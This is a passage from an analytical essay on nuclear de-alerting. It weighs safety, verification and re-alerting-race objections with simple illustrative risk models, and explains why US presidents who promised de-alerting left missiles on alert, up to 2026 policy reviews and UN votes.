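Bailey and Barish also argued that de-alerting could make the weapons less safe. Engineers design a nuclear weapon system to meet strict safety standards under particular operating conditions. If crews stored its parts separately, engineers would have to assess it again and perhaps redesign it. Crews who rarely practised going to full alert would make more mistakes when they had to. The system for sending orders to submarines would also need changes, because its designers assumed the submarines would be on alert.

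They argued that a warhead is smaller and easier to steal once it is off its missile. Spreading warheads over many stores would make each store a less tempting target, but there would be more stores to guard. Blair, by contrast, argued that the existing forces kept weapons constantly on the move, especially in Russia, which gave thieves opportunities, and that locked storage would be the best protection. Both could be right, since moving thousands of warheads is risky, but a few well-guarded stores may be safer afterwards. Neither side offered figures. The safety switch avoids this problem because the warheads stay where they are.

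Russian objections to the cost were more specific. Karas quotes the analyst Vladimir Belous, who wrote that every missile stripped of its warheads would need an electronic simulator in their place so that crews could keep checking that the missile worked. The warheads would need storage facilities with alarms and controlled temperature and humidity, each costing several million dollars. Karas was not entirely persuaded, because Russia had already agreed to deactivate most of the missiles in question, and missiles due to be scrapped don't have to stay in working order. The objection is stronger for true de-alerting, where the missiles must remain usable.

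### How much checking is enough?

In 1999 Assistant Secretary of Defense Ted Warner told Congress that the Pentagon had studied many de-alerting options and rejected them. He said that many could not be verified, and that those that could, such as removing warheads, would be dangerous to reverse in a crisis. *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, quotes his testimony. Together the two objections rule out almost every option, because shallow measures can't be verified and deep ones are dangerous to reverse. Some of the Russian experts at the EastWest Institute seminar reached a similar conclusion. They saw removing warheads as the main way to lower readiness, because they considered the alternatives ineffective, unverifiable or technically unsound, but they rejected it because the weapons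 would no longer deter anyone.

Karas could not find a measure that convincingly met all his criteria either. He wanted measures to be visible and affordable, to leave enough weapons that could survive an attack, and to take both countries about the same time to undo. But he added that how strictly to apply these criteria depends on how much weight one gives to deterrence relative to the risks of high alert.

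Kristensen and McKinzie questioned whether cheating would be worth it. They supposed that all strategic weapons on both sides were off alert and that one country secretly rearmed and attacked the other's silos with two warheads each. By their estimate, 88 warheads in American silos would survive a Russian attack, and 37 in Russian silos would survive an American one. If Russia fired its 37 at American cities, the immediate casualties could exceed 115 million. No sane government would accept that, so verification would not have to be perfect.

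The weakness of these figures is that they count all surviving warheads, including any that could no longer be launched. If crews had turned the safety switches, someone would have to reach the silos after a nuclear attack to turn the switches back. If the warheads were in depots, a surviving missile would have no warhead to carry. The argument is more convincing for submarines that are safe at sea with their warheads on board, because they have time to spend a day or more getting ready to launch.

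Kristensen and McKinzie also proposed building up verification gradually. The two governments would begin with talks, public statements and exchanges of military observers, none of which needs inspections. Next, they would remove warheads from part of their forces, such as two-thirds of the Minuteman IIIs and all of Russia's SS-19s, and inspectors would verify the removal. About 660 American and 700 Russian warheads would still be on alert, so neither country could gain much by cheating while the inspectors learned their job.

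The EastWest Institute reached a similar view after its seminar. It warned that focusing on verifying technical measures gives opponents "an easy argument" that nobody should attempt the measures because they cannot be verified. Harold Feiveson, one of Blair's co-authors in 1997, told the seminar that de-alerting did not need verification or even transparency. The institute suggested starting with very little verification and adding more as arsenals shrank and readiness fell.

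Whether Feiveson was right depends on whose mistake a measure is meant to prevent. If American crews turn their safety switches, the president cannot fire the silo missiles on a false alarm, whether or not Russia can see the switches. But a step that Russia cannot see gives it little reason to slow its own missiles. Blair and colleagues were counting on Russia to do so, because they worried most about its failing radars and exposed forces.

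## Would slower weapons have made a crisis more dangerous?

The objection that did most to defeat de-alerting was that it could lead to a re-alerting race in a crisis. Opponents accepted that slower weapons might be safer in quiet times, but they feared that frightened leaders would want their weapons ready again. Each side would then hurry to restore its weapons because it thought the other would finish first.

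Suppose two countries have taken the warheads off their missiles, and a quarrel between them turns into fighting. One government orders its crews to start putting warheads back, perhaps only as a precaution. The other sees the trucks moving and can't tell whether this is a precaution or preparation for an attack, so its crews start too. Both know that for some hours or days one of them may have armed missiles while the other has none. The first to finish could destroy the other's weapons before they are ready, but only if it acts soon, so each government now has a reason to start a nuclear war that neither wanted at first. The slower side can foresee this, so it hurries even more.

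### How opponents made the case

Bailey and Barish expected that, long before any crisis, each country would worry that the other could restore its forces faster. Both would work on speeding up the process and might cut corners on safety and security. They would also have to rehearse it, because a country that never practised would be too slow in a crisis, but legislators might cut the funding for rehearsals in peacetime. Once a race to restore forces began, neither side would know whether the other "was likely to stop at the brink". Host countries would start to see foreign inspectors as enemy agents and would probably restrict them, which would make the crisis worse.

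In October 1998, two months after Bailey and Barish published, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also opposed further de-alerting. Advocates mainly worried about Russia's warning and command systems, and the task force did not see how slowing American weapons would fix those. Brown and Lewis quote its judgement that it would be "unwise in the extreme" to "do violence to the stability of the force" for such a reason. They also report that the Board and others warned more broadly that each side might feel bound to re-alert on a rigid schedule, and that the other might then attack early. De-alerting was meant to give the president more time, but in such a crisis it could put him under more pressure.

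Kristensen and McKinzie write that the task force wanted the United States to negotiate mutual steps and thought acting alone would be counterproductive. But they point out that Russia had reciprocated earlier unilateral American steps.

The British government made a similar argument that year when it refused to end its continuous submarine patrols. It said that having to send a submarine to sea during a crisis could escalate the crisis, and that separating warheads from missiles could force "earlier and hastier decision making". The same fear led the Pentagon to object in 1999 to measures that would be dangerous to reverse, and the Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review repeated the concern.

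### A leader who does not dare

Bailey and Barish also had the opposite worry, that an American president who knew re-alerting might provoke an attack could decide not to risk it. An enemy who expected him to hesitate would then have less to fear. They quote Senator Bob Smith of New Hampshire, who concluded that de-alerting was really "a permanent act of disarmament".

Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, used this to argue for high alert in 2012. He told Congress that ready missiles give a president the most time to consider his options because they can be used quickly. Global Zero's commission, whose members included General James Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command, said almost the reverse. It said that ready missiles and the command system built around them put "a severe constraint on presidential deliberation". Payne and the commission seem to have had different crises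 in mind. A president with ready missiles can put off every decision in a confrontation that builds up over weeks, but he has only minutes to decide whether to launch if a warning suddenly reports that missiles are on their way to his silos.

Bailey and Barish therefore predicted that leaders would be both too quick and too slow to put weapons back on alert. Both can happen in the same crisis if one side hurries while the other holds back, which is the worst case for the side that holds back. But if both leaders are afraid to go first, there is no race, so opponents of taking weapons off alert can't treat both dangers as certain and add them up.

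### Schelling's burglar

The reasoning behind the race is older than de-alerting. The economist Thomas Schelling worked it out in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a defence think tank. He reprinted the paper in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published 1960).

A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

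Schelling wanted to know whether such fears make each other worse when both people are calculating sensibly. He gave each of two players a fixed chance of attacking for no good reason, through madness or by mistake, and assumed that both players knew both chances. If both chances were low enough, the players held back, and further layers of suspicion added nothing to the danger, but if either chance was above a critical level, both attacked.

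Fear did build up gradually when Schelling changed the assumptions. If the two men shoot from nerves, each one's nervousness makes the other more nervous. Governments with imperfect warning systems can rationally do something similar. A government that fears an attack may tell its crews to act on weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm, which gives its rival a reason to lower its own standard of evidence.

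This part of the analysis supports the case for de-alerting, because it describes forces that can attack on the strength of a warning, and slower weapons would break the link between warning and attack. Opponents can draw on Schelling's argument about vulnerability. He thought the nuclear balance was stable only if neither side could destroy the other's ability to strike back by striking first. A country might even gain by visibly weakening its own capacity for surprise attack, or by helping to protect its rival against one.

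Schelling cared more about whether weapons could survive an attack than about how fast they could fire. In his December 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he called for forces that could survive and would not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

### When would striking first look better?

A small model shows why survival matters so much. Let L1 be the loss a country expects if it strikes first, L2 its loss if the other side strikes first, and *p* the chance, in its leader's mind, that the other side is going to strike. Striking costs L1 for certain. Waiting costs nothing if the other side holds back and L2 if it doesn't, which averages out at *p* × L2. Striking therefore looks better when

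*p* > L1/L2.

This example uses invented losses, with L2 set at 100, to compare two kinds of enemy. One keeps its weapons in a few known places, so a first strike would destroy most of them and the retaliation would be light. If L1 is 20, the threshold is 0.2, and a leader who sees a one-in-four chance of being attacked would do better, on this arithmetic, to strike. The other enemy has a secure submarine force that would retaliate almost in full. If L1 is 95, the threshold is 0.95, and the same leader would be foolish to strike.

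Schelling framed the choice around two mistakes: striking when the other side would have held back, and waiting when it was about to attack. Against the weapons in known places, striking wrongly means a loss of 20, and waiting wrongly means an extra loss of 80. Against the submarines, those figures are 95 and 5.

Each country's threshold for striking would change during a re-alerting race. At first, neither country could strike. Once one had armed enough missiles to hit the other's depots, its threshold would be low, but it would rise again as the other's warheads left storage. A leader who was ahead would briefly find striking tempting, and would know that the opportunity was about to end.

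The danger therefore depends heavily on how much sooner one side regains its readiness than the other. Russian experts at the EastWest Institute seminar said that the side that finished first might seize the chance to strike, and that the other might use sabotage to slow it down. They considered it almost impossible to make the two countries' preparation times equal and to monitor them as well.

The model leaves out a lot. It treats *p* as given, although *p* rises when the other side sees preparations. It offers only two choices, whereas a real leader could also hide his weapons, arm more of them or call the other side. It assumes he knows what the losses would be, though a general who promised a clean first strike might be wrong. It also gives no special weight to having started a nuclear war that might otherwise never have happened. Many leaders would surely refuse to strike even at a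 *p* well above the threshold.

Kristensen and McKinzie argue that even vulnerable forces would deter an attack. In their example, red and blue each have ten missiles in silos, all off alert, with ten warheads on every missile. Blue gets ready first and fires two missiles, which puts two warheads on each red silo and leaves blue with 80 in reserve. Each red missile has a 95% chance of being destroyed. The chance that all ten are destroyed is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance that at least one survives, with enough warheads to hit ten cities.

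This is a terrible gamble compared with peace, but a frightened leader would be comparing it with being attacked. If the loss of ten cities counts as 100, and blue would lose just as much if red struck first, then L1 is about 40 and the threshold is about 0.4. That is twice the threshold for weapons in known places, but far below the one for submarines. The surviving missile might also still be off alert, and blue could use its reserve to attack it again. In this example, a first strike would be reckless, but a leader who was already fairly sure of being attacked might still order one.

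### Which risk is larger?

A re-alerting race may be a real danger, but it has to be weighed against the danger that de-alerting removes. Ford distinguishes the risk of deliberate nuclear use from the risk of an accident, and argues that the debate stalled because measures that reduce one may increase the other. Analysts at RAND defined first-strike stability as the likelihood that nobody carries out a large nuclear first strike over a period such as the next hundred years. Small yearly risks add up over that long, so a risk of 0.05% a year comes to about 5% over a century.

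Invented numbers can illustrate the comparison. Suppose that with weapons on alert, a false alarm reaches a leader once every 20 years, and the leader would launch in 1% of those cases. The risk of a mistaken launch is then 5% × 1%, or 0.05% a year. Now suppose that with weapons off alert, a serious crisis comes once every 50 years, and re-alerting leads to war in 1% of crises. The risk of war from re-alerting is then 2% × 1%, or 0.02% a year, so de-alerting is safer. If re-alerting led to war in 10% of crises, that risk would be 0.2% a year, four times the risk of staying on alert. The two risks are equal when re-alerting leads to war in 2.5% of crises.

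One serious crisis every 50 years is also the rate that Barrett, Baum and Hostetler thought most likely. Their estimates of the risk from false warnings give very different break-even points.

| Yearly risk of a launch on a false warning | Share of crises in which re-alerting would have to cause war for the risks to be equal |
|---|---|
| 0.02% (bottom of their range) | 1% |
| 0.05% (the invented example) | 2.5% |
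| 0.9% (their median) | 45% |
| 7% (top of their range) | More than 100%, so de-alerting would always be safer |

At the median, opponents of de-alerting would have to believe that nearly half of all re-alertings end in nuclear war, while at the bottom of the range they would only have to believe that one in a hundred does. People who disagree about de-alerting may be assuming values from different rows of this table.

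The invented example needs two corrections, one in favor of de-alerting and one against it. First, crises are dangerous even with weapons on alert, so only the extra danger from re-alerting should count against de-alerting. If 2% of crises would lead to war anyway, the break-even rises from 2.5% to 4.5%. Second, re-alerted weapons can again be launched on a false alarm, and leaders are most likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis. If they believe one only during a crisis, and both countries re-alert at the start of every crisis, de-alerting removes very little of the risk of such a launch. Much of its value therefore depends on whether leaders would be willing to keep their weapons off alert during a crisis.

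### Forces that need not join the race

Countries could more easily tolerate a rival arming in a crisis if some of their own weapons were safe from attack. Walter Slocombe, a former senior Pentagon official who opposed many de-alerting proposals, told the EastWest Institute seminar that a mobilisation race is dangerous because of "the fear that it will leave the loser in a decisively disadvantageous position". A country confident that its rival can't gain a large advantage can let the rival arm without responding. Advocates of de-alerting at the seminar agreed, and added that a force able to survive an attack could stay at low alert throughout a crisis and still deter.

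The best reply to the objection is a force that could still retaliate after a first strike. In the model, having one makes the difference between a threshold of 0.2 and one of 0.95. Kristensen and McKinzie think that enough submarines hidden at sea would provide this, and that the submarines themselves could be off alert. They cite a 2012 Defense Department report, according to which a Russian first strike could not stop the United States from retaliating, mainly because of its submarines.

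Britain already keeps its nuclear weapons hidden but slow to fire. In its 1998 defence review, it refused to end submarine patrols but put the submarine on patrol at several days' notice to fire. The government evidently thought hiding the submarine was much more important than being able to fire quickly.

America's secure submarines make a Russian first strike pointless, but they don't protect Russian missiles in silos or Russian submarines in port. In a crisis, a Russian leader with most of his weapons in known places would still want to get them ready quickly, and American officers would see him doing it. Both countries need a core of weapons that can survive an attack, and Russia's was much weaker in the 1990s and 2000s. The command system must also survive, which is why Ford wanted to strengthen it.

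The answer also depends on how many warheads each missile carries. Kristensen and McKinzie concede that quick launch becomes important when one attacking warhead can destroy a missile carrying several. If each missile carries only one, an attacker who aims two warheads at each silo uses more warheads than he destroys. By 2012 nearly all American silo missiles carried only one warhead, while Russia still loaded as many as it could on each of its missiles.

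Blair proposed a way to keep a core of weapons that could survive an attack without having any on alert. Each country would have stored warheads in neighbouring silos and submarine tubes, and 143 bomber warheads at air bases, for a total reserve of about 500. He expected these to be spread widely enough that plenty would survive even if the other side secretly rearmed and attacked.

### Rules for going back on alert

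Another reply is that governments could agree in advance on how to re-alert. Blair considered strict rules essential if countries moved their warheads to depots. The rules might require each government to announce that it was re-alerting, restore only a few weapons at a time and wait for the other to catch up before continuing. Neither would then get far enough ahead to disarm the other, and each pause would give them a chance to stop re-alerting.

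The rules would have to hold when trust was lowest. A government that expected an attack within days might not wait for its enemy to catch up. Bailey and Barish were probably right that such a government would also restrict foreign inspectors.

Harold Feiveson suggested almost the opposite to the EastWest Institute seminar, arguing that the danger of a race to re-alert was exaggerated if some forces could survive an attack and some de-alerting measures were not transparent. A rival that cannot see American crews turning safety switches has nothing to react to when the crews turn them back. But it also has no proof that the missiles were ever slow, and in a crisis it may assume that they are all ready. The more a country shows its rival to win its trust, the more alarming a visible reversal will be.

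### Would alert forces do any better?

Kristensen and McKinzie call the fear that de-alerted forces would race back to alert in a crisis a "straw man", because forces already on high alert would race as well. By their estimate, in 2012 the United States had 921 of its 2,694 strategic warheads on alert and Russia had 893 of its 2,547. Both planned to ready many of the rest in a crisis. Submarines would leave port, bombers would load weapons and move to other bases, and Russian mobile missiles would drive into the forests, much of it in view of the other side's satellites. They also estimated that Russia would need 943 warheads to attack the American nuclear forces, slightly more than it had on alert, so American officers could easily have concluded from Russian preparations that a first strike was coming. Blair likewise wrote that the existing forces were "prone to break-neck re-alerting".

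Kristensen and McKinzie are right that keeping weapons on alert doesn't prevent a race, but they go too far when they say that a race today would logically be just as destabilising. When both countries already have about 900 warheads ready, readying another hundred changes little. But if both kept all their warheads in a few depots, the first ten to be ready could decide the outcome.

Their point about time is stronger. They would much prefer a race lasting three months to one lasting three hours, because leaders could use the months to think and negotiate. But only storing warheads in depots would make the race last months, and that gathers them into a few places. Although safety switches would add far less time, the side that finished rearming first would also gain much less, because the other side's warheads would still be spread over hundreds of silos. The objection is therefore strongest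 against storing warheads in depots when neither country has a secure force elsewhere, and weakest against switching off silo missiles while submarines remain hidden at sea.

### What experience can show

Nobody has seen a re-alerting race between two countries that had taken all their weapons off alert. Kristensen and McKinzie reviewed the literature and found that nearly every study only discussed the arguments for and against, without analysing how a crisis would unfold. As far as they could tell, the few studies that did analyse this were secret, and some seemed to be missing. At least in public, the claim that re-alerting would lead to war rests on reasoning alone, and so do the claims that agreed rules or extra months would prevent it.

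Some evidence comes from crises in which a country raised its alert level from a high starting point. The United States readied more nuclear forces during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in 1969 when it feared a wider war between the Soviet Union and China, and during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. These cases show that frightened leaders do raise alert levels, and that doing so need not lead to nuclear war. But many American weapons were on alert throughout, so having a few more or fewer ready could not have decided a war.

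The reductions since 1991 are also only a partial test. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that loading nuclear weapons back onto ships in a tense period could send "an unintended and possibly exaggerated signal", but two years later he carried out the order to take them off. Kristensen and McKinzie say that none of the steps of the following two decades proved destabilising. Ford replies that the weapons were mostly ones nobody needed any more, and that both countries kept strong forces on alert behind them. These reductions support slowing part of an arsenal while the rest stays ready, but they don't show what would happen if the whole arsenal were slow.

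The nearest examples of slower weapons are in Asia. The EastWest Institute reported in 2009 that India and Pakistan were understood to keep their warheads apart from their missiles, and that China was said to do the same with some of its warheads. Some participants in the institute's seminar thought a regional crisis could start a race to put weapons back on alert, and might tempt one side to disrupt the other's preparations with conventional weapons. Others thought this less likely, because these governments saw nuclear weapons more as political tools than as weapons to fight with.

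## Why did leaders who promised de-alerting not carry it out?

George W. Bush and Barack Obama both called for de-alerting while running for president. As president, each had the Pentagon review the nuclear forces and then left the missiles on alert. Fear of a re-alerting race was only part of the reason. Opponents had published their warning about such a race in 1998, before either man made his promise, and the Bush administration gave a different reason when it refused to de-alert.

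### Proposals before the promises

In January 1973 Fred Iklé, a strategist at RAND, asked in the journal *Foreign Affairs* whether nuclear deterrence could last out the century. He feared that forces built for prompt retaliation would one day fail through an accident or a misjudgement. He wanted both superpowers to rely instead on weapons that could survive an attack but could not be launched quickly. Later that year he became head of the US government's arms control agency, and for most of the 1980s he ran policy at the Pentagon under Ronald Reagan. Yet the silo missiles stayed ready, with a fairly steady 97 to 99 percent of them on alert, according to the EastWest Institute.

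The idea drew more attention after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *Global Zero Alert for Nuclear Forces* (1995), Blair argued that no country should keep any nuclear weapon ready for immediate launch. A year later the Canberra Commission, a group of experts and former officials convened by the Australian government, recommended taking nuclear forces off alert as an early step towards abolishing them. Its members included General Butler, a former commander of the American strategic forces. Ford quotes the commission's claim that de-alerting would "reduce dramatically the chance of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear weapons launch".

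In May 2000 the five recognised nuclear powers accepted de-alerting in principle. They belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits them to pursue disarmament and the other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. At a conference in New York, the treaty's members agreed on thirteen steps towards disarmament, which included reducing the operational status of nuclear weapons. But the text gave no numbers, method or deadline for the reduction, so it would have been hard to show that any government had broken the agreement.

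### Bush and the review of 2002

Bush made his promise that same month, in a speech on 23 May. He accused the Clinton administration of being stuck in the Cold War and said that the United States should take "as many weapons as possible" off high alert. In the same passage, quoted at greater length in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Leaders Urge Taking Weapons Off Hair-Trigger Alert* (2015), he said that preparing to launch within minutes of a warning had made sense when the superpowers were rivals, but that for two nations at peace it might create "unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch". He did not say in this passage that Russia had to act too, although "as many weapons as possible" did not commit him to a number.

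The matter then went to the Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department's formal study of nuclear forces and policy for a new administration. Its 2002 report was secret, but parts leaked. According to Brown and Lewis, the reviewers concluded that American forces were not on hair-trigger alert, because rigorous safeguards kept them safe and under control.

This addressed the risks Bush had named, accidents and unauthorised launches, but not Blair's main worry, a valid launch order based on a false warning. Bush had described the quick-launch posture behind that danger but had not mentioned the danger itself, so his officials could respond to his speech without changing anything.

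### Obama and the review of 2010

The next push came in January 2007, when former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, former defence secretary William Perry and former senator Sam Nunn called for a world without nuclear weapons in *The Wall Street Journal*. Two were Republicans and two were Democrats. Their first proposed step was to change the Cold War posture of deployed weapons to give leaders more warning time.

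Obama took up the idea that October in a speech at DePaul University in Chicago. He promised to seek Russia's cooperation in taking both countries' ballistic missiles "off hair-trigger alert". His promise was more specific than Bush's but easier to abandon, because it depended on Russia. Obama also called the readiness to launch at a moment's notice "a dangerous relic of the Cold War".

Resistance surfaced within six weeks of President Obama's inauguration. In February 2009 the head of the Air Force, General Norton Schwartz, described the alert posture as "anything but hair trigger". A news service reported his remarks as a rejection of Obama's pledge.

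The Defense Department published its review in April 2010. The reviewers had considered keeping fewer silo missiles on alert and fewer submarines at sea. They decided against both because an enemy might be tempted to attack before the United States had finished re-alerting. They wrote that the alert posture should stay as it was "for the present".

This is a strong reason to keep submarines at sea, but a weaker reason not to make silo missiles slower to launch while submarines stay hidden. Advocates had also proposed leaving submarines on patrol at lower readiness rather than keeping them in port.

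Obama got smaller measures instead. The missiles would stay aimed at the open ocean, the government would spend more on the command system, and the Pentagon would study new ways of basing silo missiles so they could better survive an attack. Brown and Lewis thought these steps might make "a small difference at the margins", and doubted the Air Force could afford new mobile missiles. In 2013 Obama also told the military to plan less around launching under attack, but the missiles could still be launched that way.

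### The later reviews and the position in 2026

Donald Trump's first review, in 2018, rejected de-alerting on much the same grounds as Obama's. Joe Biden's, in 2022, kept the silo missiles on day-to-day alert while saying that the United States did not rely on launching them under attack. Neither man had promised de-alerting in his campaign.

The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) explains that the Pentagon chose that year to carry out a less formal "nuclear strategy review". Elbridge Colby, the department's head of policy, leads it. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that he and Admiral Richard Correll, the commander of STRATCOM, previewed the unpublished review at a conference on 5 August. They said it would recommend more options for limited nuclear strikes, which probably means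 more short-range, lower-yield weapons, but would not change the government's public statements about when it would use nuclear weapons. Their reported remarks were about which weapons a president should have, not how quickly crews should be able to launch them.

One part of the review could still affect the pressure to launch quickly. NBC News reported that the review would put less weight on "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be fired. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms control, argues that this requirement gives Russia and China a reason to launch early in a crisis. If so, giving it less weight would make it easier for them to wait. Congress, however, has paid to reopen launch tubes on American submarines and told the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on the Minuteman III. The extra warheads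 would make the missiles' silos more tempting targets and add to the pressure to fire early.

The number of weapons on high alert has changed little since 2009. That year, the EastWest Institute counted about 1,000 American and 1,200 Russian warheads on alert. Kristensen and McKinzie's estimates for 2012 add up to about 1,800, and SIPRI's worldwide figure for January 2026 is 2,100 to 2,200, nearly all of them American or Russian. The three sources may count differently, so the dip and recovery may not be real.

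Obama's plan to work with Russia would also be harder to revive now. New START expired in February 2026, and Bunn reports that almost all dialogue between the two countries has been cut off.

### The votes at the United Nations

Countries without nuclear weapons have made the same demand in the UN General Assembly. In 2007 Chile, New Zealand, Nigeria, Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution on "decreasing the operational readiness of nuclear weapons systems", which called for practical steps towards taking every nuclear weapon off high alert. Malaysia joined them later, and the six submitted the working paper *Taking action on de-alerting* as the De-Alerting Group. According to UN News' *General Assembly seeks to minimize threat posed by nuclear weapons* (2007), the Assembly recognised that high readiness made the use of nuclear weapons more likely, including by accident.

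The Jerusalem Post's *UN c'tee* reports that the United States, Britain and France opposed the resolution in its first vote, in the Assembly's disarmament committee. China and many NATO members abstained, and Russia did not vote. Britain's disarmament ambassador, John Duncan, said that "a lot of de-alerting has been done" and that the number of weapons and their spread to other countries mattered more. This was a reasonable argument for Britain, whose submarines were at several days' notice to fire, but a poor defence of the American and Russian postures.

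The full Assembly adopted the resolution that December. The UN General Assembly's *Decreasing the operational readiness of nuclear weapons systems* (2018) is the seventh version and lists five others between 2008 and 2016. Support grew between 2010, when the resolution passed by 157 votes to 3 with 22 abstentions, and 2014, when it passed by 166 to 4 with 11. Most of the new supporters had probably abstained before. By 2014 Russia had joined the three Western nuclear powers in voting against the resolution, so the countries with nearly all the weapons on high alert were now openly opposed.

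After 2018 the resolution seems to have lost momentum. Its sponsors had introduced it every second year since 2008, but it is missing from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2022* (2022) and from the group's list for 2024. Sweden's 2022 application to join NATO may have made it a less willing sponsor, but that is only a guess.

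A rival resolution from India, "Reducing nuclear danger", has lasted longer. India has proposed it since 1998, and the Assembly adopted it by 119 votes to 49 in 2022 and by 124 to 50 in 2024. India condemns "hair-trigger alert" in its text, while the sponsors of the other resolution avoided both that phrase and the word "de-alerting". Their milder wording may be one reason their resolution met much less opposition, though the two texts also differ in other ways.

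General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding, and the governments that voted against these ones faced no visible consequences. Most countries wanted lower alert levels, but the votes do not seem to have changed any.

### How far does the strategic argument explain the refusals?

There is a fairly good case for taking the official reason at face value, because the argument predates Obama's promise and was not invented to get him out of it. The Defense Science Board warned about re-alerting in 1998, the Pentagon repeated the warning to Congress in 1999, and the reviews of 2010 and 2018 repeated it again under presidents of different parties. Britain had independently reached a similar view.

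But the objection that de-alerting is dangerous can't be the whole explanation. The 2002 reviewers said that the problem Bush had described did not exist, and the EastWest Institute found in 2009 that this was still the main objection. An official who thinks there is no real problem has little reason to look for a safer form of de-alerting, such as slowing only the silo missiles.

The failure of another proposal suggests that fear of a re-alerting race was not the only obstacle. In agreements of 1998 and 2000, the United States and Russia planned a joint centre for exchanging data from their early-warning systems, so that each could help the other recognise a false alarm. The centre never opened, even though it would have left every missile as ready as before and so could not have caused a re-alerting race. The EastWest Institute attributes the failure to various difficulties, including secrecy,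 and the Obama administration tried to revive the idea with little success. Such difficulties would also have hindered a joint plan for de-alerting.

### The people who ran the reviews

In both cases the president left it to the department that operates the missiles to carry out his promise. Some of the American experts at the EastWest Institute's seminar thought this was a mistake. They said the organisations that run nuclear forces can't be expected to propose de-alerting, because it would mean changing basic aims that only a president has the authority to change. In their view, presidents had "acquiesced in this institutional resistance".

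Officers at the seminar pointed out that presidential directives on nuclear weapons do not use the word "alert", and concluded that alert levels were a tactical matter best left to the people who handle the weapons. If presidents don't mention alert levels, the military will set them to meet whatever targets the president has approved. A president who wants missiles to take longer to launch has to say so, and probably change the war plans too.

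In 2016 General Eugene Habiger, another former head of STRATCOM, said more bluntly that the services would do nothing until "the Big Kahuna" told them to take the missiles off alert, and that they would then do it "within hours" (Wright 2016, *The Case for Ending Hair-Trigger Alert*). Habiger had commanded the silo missiles and wanted their alert level lowered. His remark is good evidence that the military was waiting for an order and would have obeyed one.

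Other retired officers agreed with him. General Cartwright wanted postures that would give leaders 24 to 72 hours to assess a threat. William Odom, Brzezinski's military aide during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, later became a general and director of the National Security Agency. In 1999 he called launching hundreds of warheads after a few minutes' thought "an absurd way to go to war" and said that it made sense "to completely de-alert".

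All of them spoke after leaving the service. They may have finally been free to say what they thought, or they may have found it easier to favour slower launches once they were no longer responsible for the missiles. Their statements show that people who knew the forces well could reject the Pentagon's conclusion, but not that serving officers overruled Bush or Obama. The public record fits a less dramatic account, in which the Pentagon recommended continuing its existing practice and the president did not insist on changing it.

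### The argument over "hair-trigger"

Both presidents had used the phrase "hair-trigger", and officials objected to it for years. The dispute intensified in the autumn of 2007, while the Assembly was considering the first UN resolution. The American disarmament ambassador, Christina Rocca, denied that US forces were on hair-trigger alert. Blair replied that presidents would be "going to war by checklist", with little margin for error, and that this gave the system "a hair-trigger quality".

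The two sides had different failures in mind. A gun with a hair trigger can go off if somebody jostles it, but Walter Slocombe said American weapons were more like a pistol in a holster, with a safety catch that opens only when someone sends the combination. He described the hardware accurately, but Blair was worried about the person who sends the combination and how little time he would have to think first.

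Lewis (2007), in *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert*, wasn't sure that the phrase "hair trigger" was helpful, although he agreed with Blair that people might perform badly under such pressure. His doubt seems justified. The phrase is vivid, but critics can answer it by pointing to locks and codes, as the 2002 reviewers did. That let them reject the description without dealing with decision time.

Better wording would probably not have changed the outcome, though. The sponsors of the UN resolution used the sober term "operational readiness", and the United States, Britain and France still voted against the resolution.

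### Disarmament by another name

Ford argues that de-alerting became suspect because of who called for it. Many advocates openly wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. In 1998 the UN's head of disarmament, Jayantha Dhanapala, described de-alerting as a "stepping stone" to that goal. Officials who expected to need a deterrent for decades therefore wondered whether the proposals were meant to be compatible with keeping one. Ford thinks this made it easy to dismiss advocates as disingenuous, including those, such as Blair and Sagan, who had made a serious case about accidents.

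A good deal of evidence supports Ford's view. The Canberra Commission and the four statesmen of 2007 both presented de-alerting as part of a plan for abolition. Senator Smith had called de-alerting permanent disarmament in the 1990s. Ford had been a diplomat in the Bush administration, so he had probably also heard the suspicion he described from colleagues.

This explanation is less convincing for Obama. He openly shared the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, so he is unlikely to have rejected de-alerting because of its link to that goal, though he had to deal with people who might have. He signed New START two days after the Pentagon published its review, and he needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty. A fight over alert levels that spring could have lost him votes, and he may have decided that the treaty mattered more.

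Most of the Russian experts at the EastWest Institute seminar would accept de-alerting as an interim step for weapons that a treaty was going to eliminate anyway, but not as an end in itself. In effect, they were offering deactivation, which takes weapons out of service before they are dismantled.

### Russia's silos

Obama had promised to work with Russia on de-alerting, but Russia had more to lose from it than the United States did. The Russian experts considered launch on warning especially important for their country because most of its warheads were in silos. They also worried that accurate conventional weapons could destroy stored warheads, and wanted to see what the United States would do about missile defence in Europe before agreeing to much.

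American advocates of de-alerting argued that Russia did not behave as if it seriously expected a surprise attack. It left most of its missile submarines in port, where such an attack could have destroyed them, instead of sending them to sea. But Russia may have done this simply because it was short of money and working submarines.

Russian reluctance explains well why there was no joint agreement, but not why the United States didn't act on its own. American crews could have turned the safety switches in their silos whatever Russia did, and George H. W. Bush had acted first in 1991 without waiting for a treaty. The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review did not cite Russian refusal as the reason for keeping American missiles on alert.

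### A promise that was cheap to break

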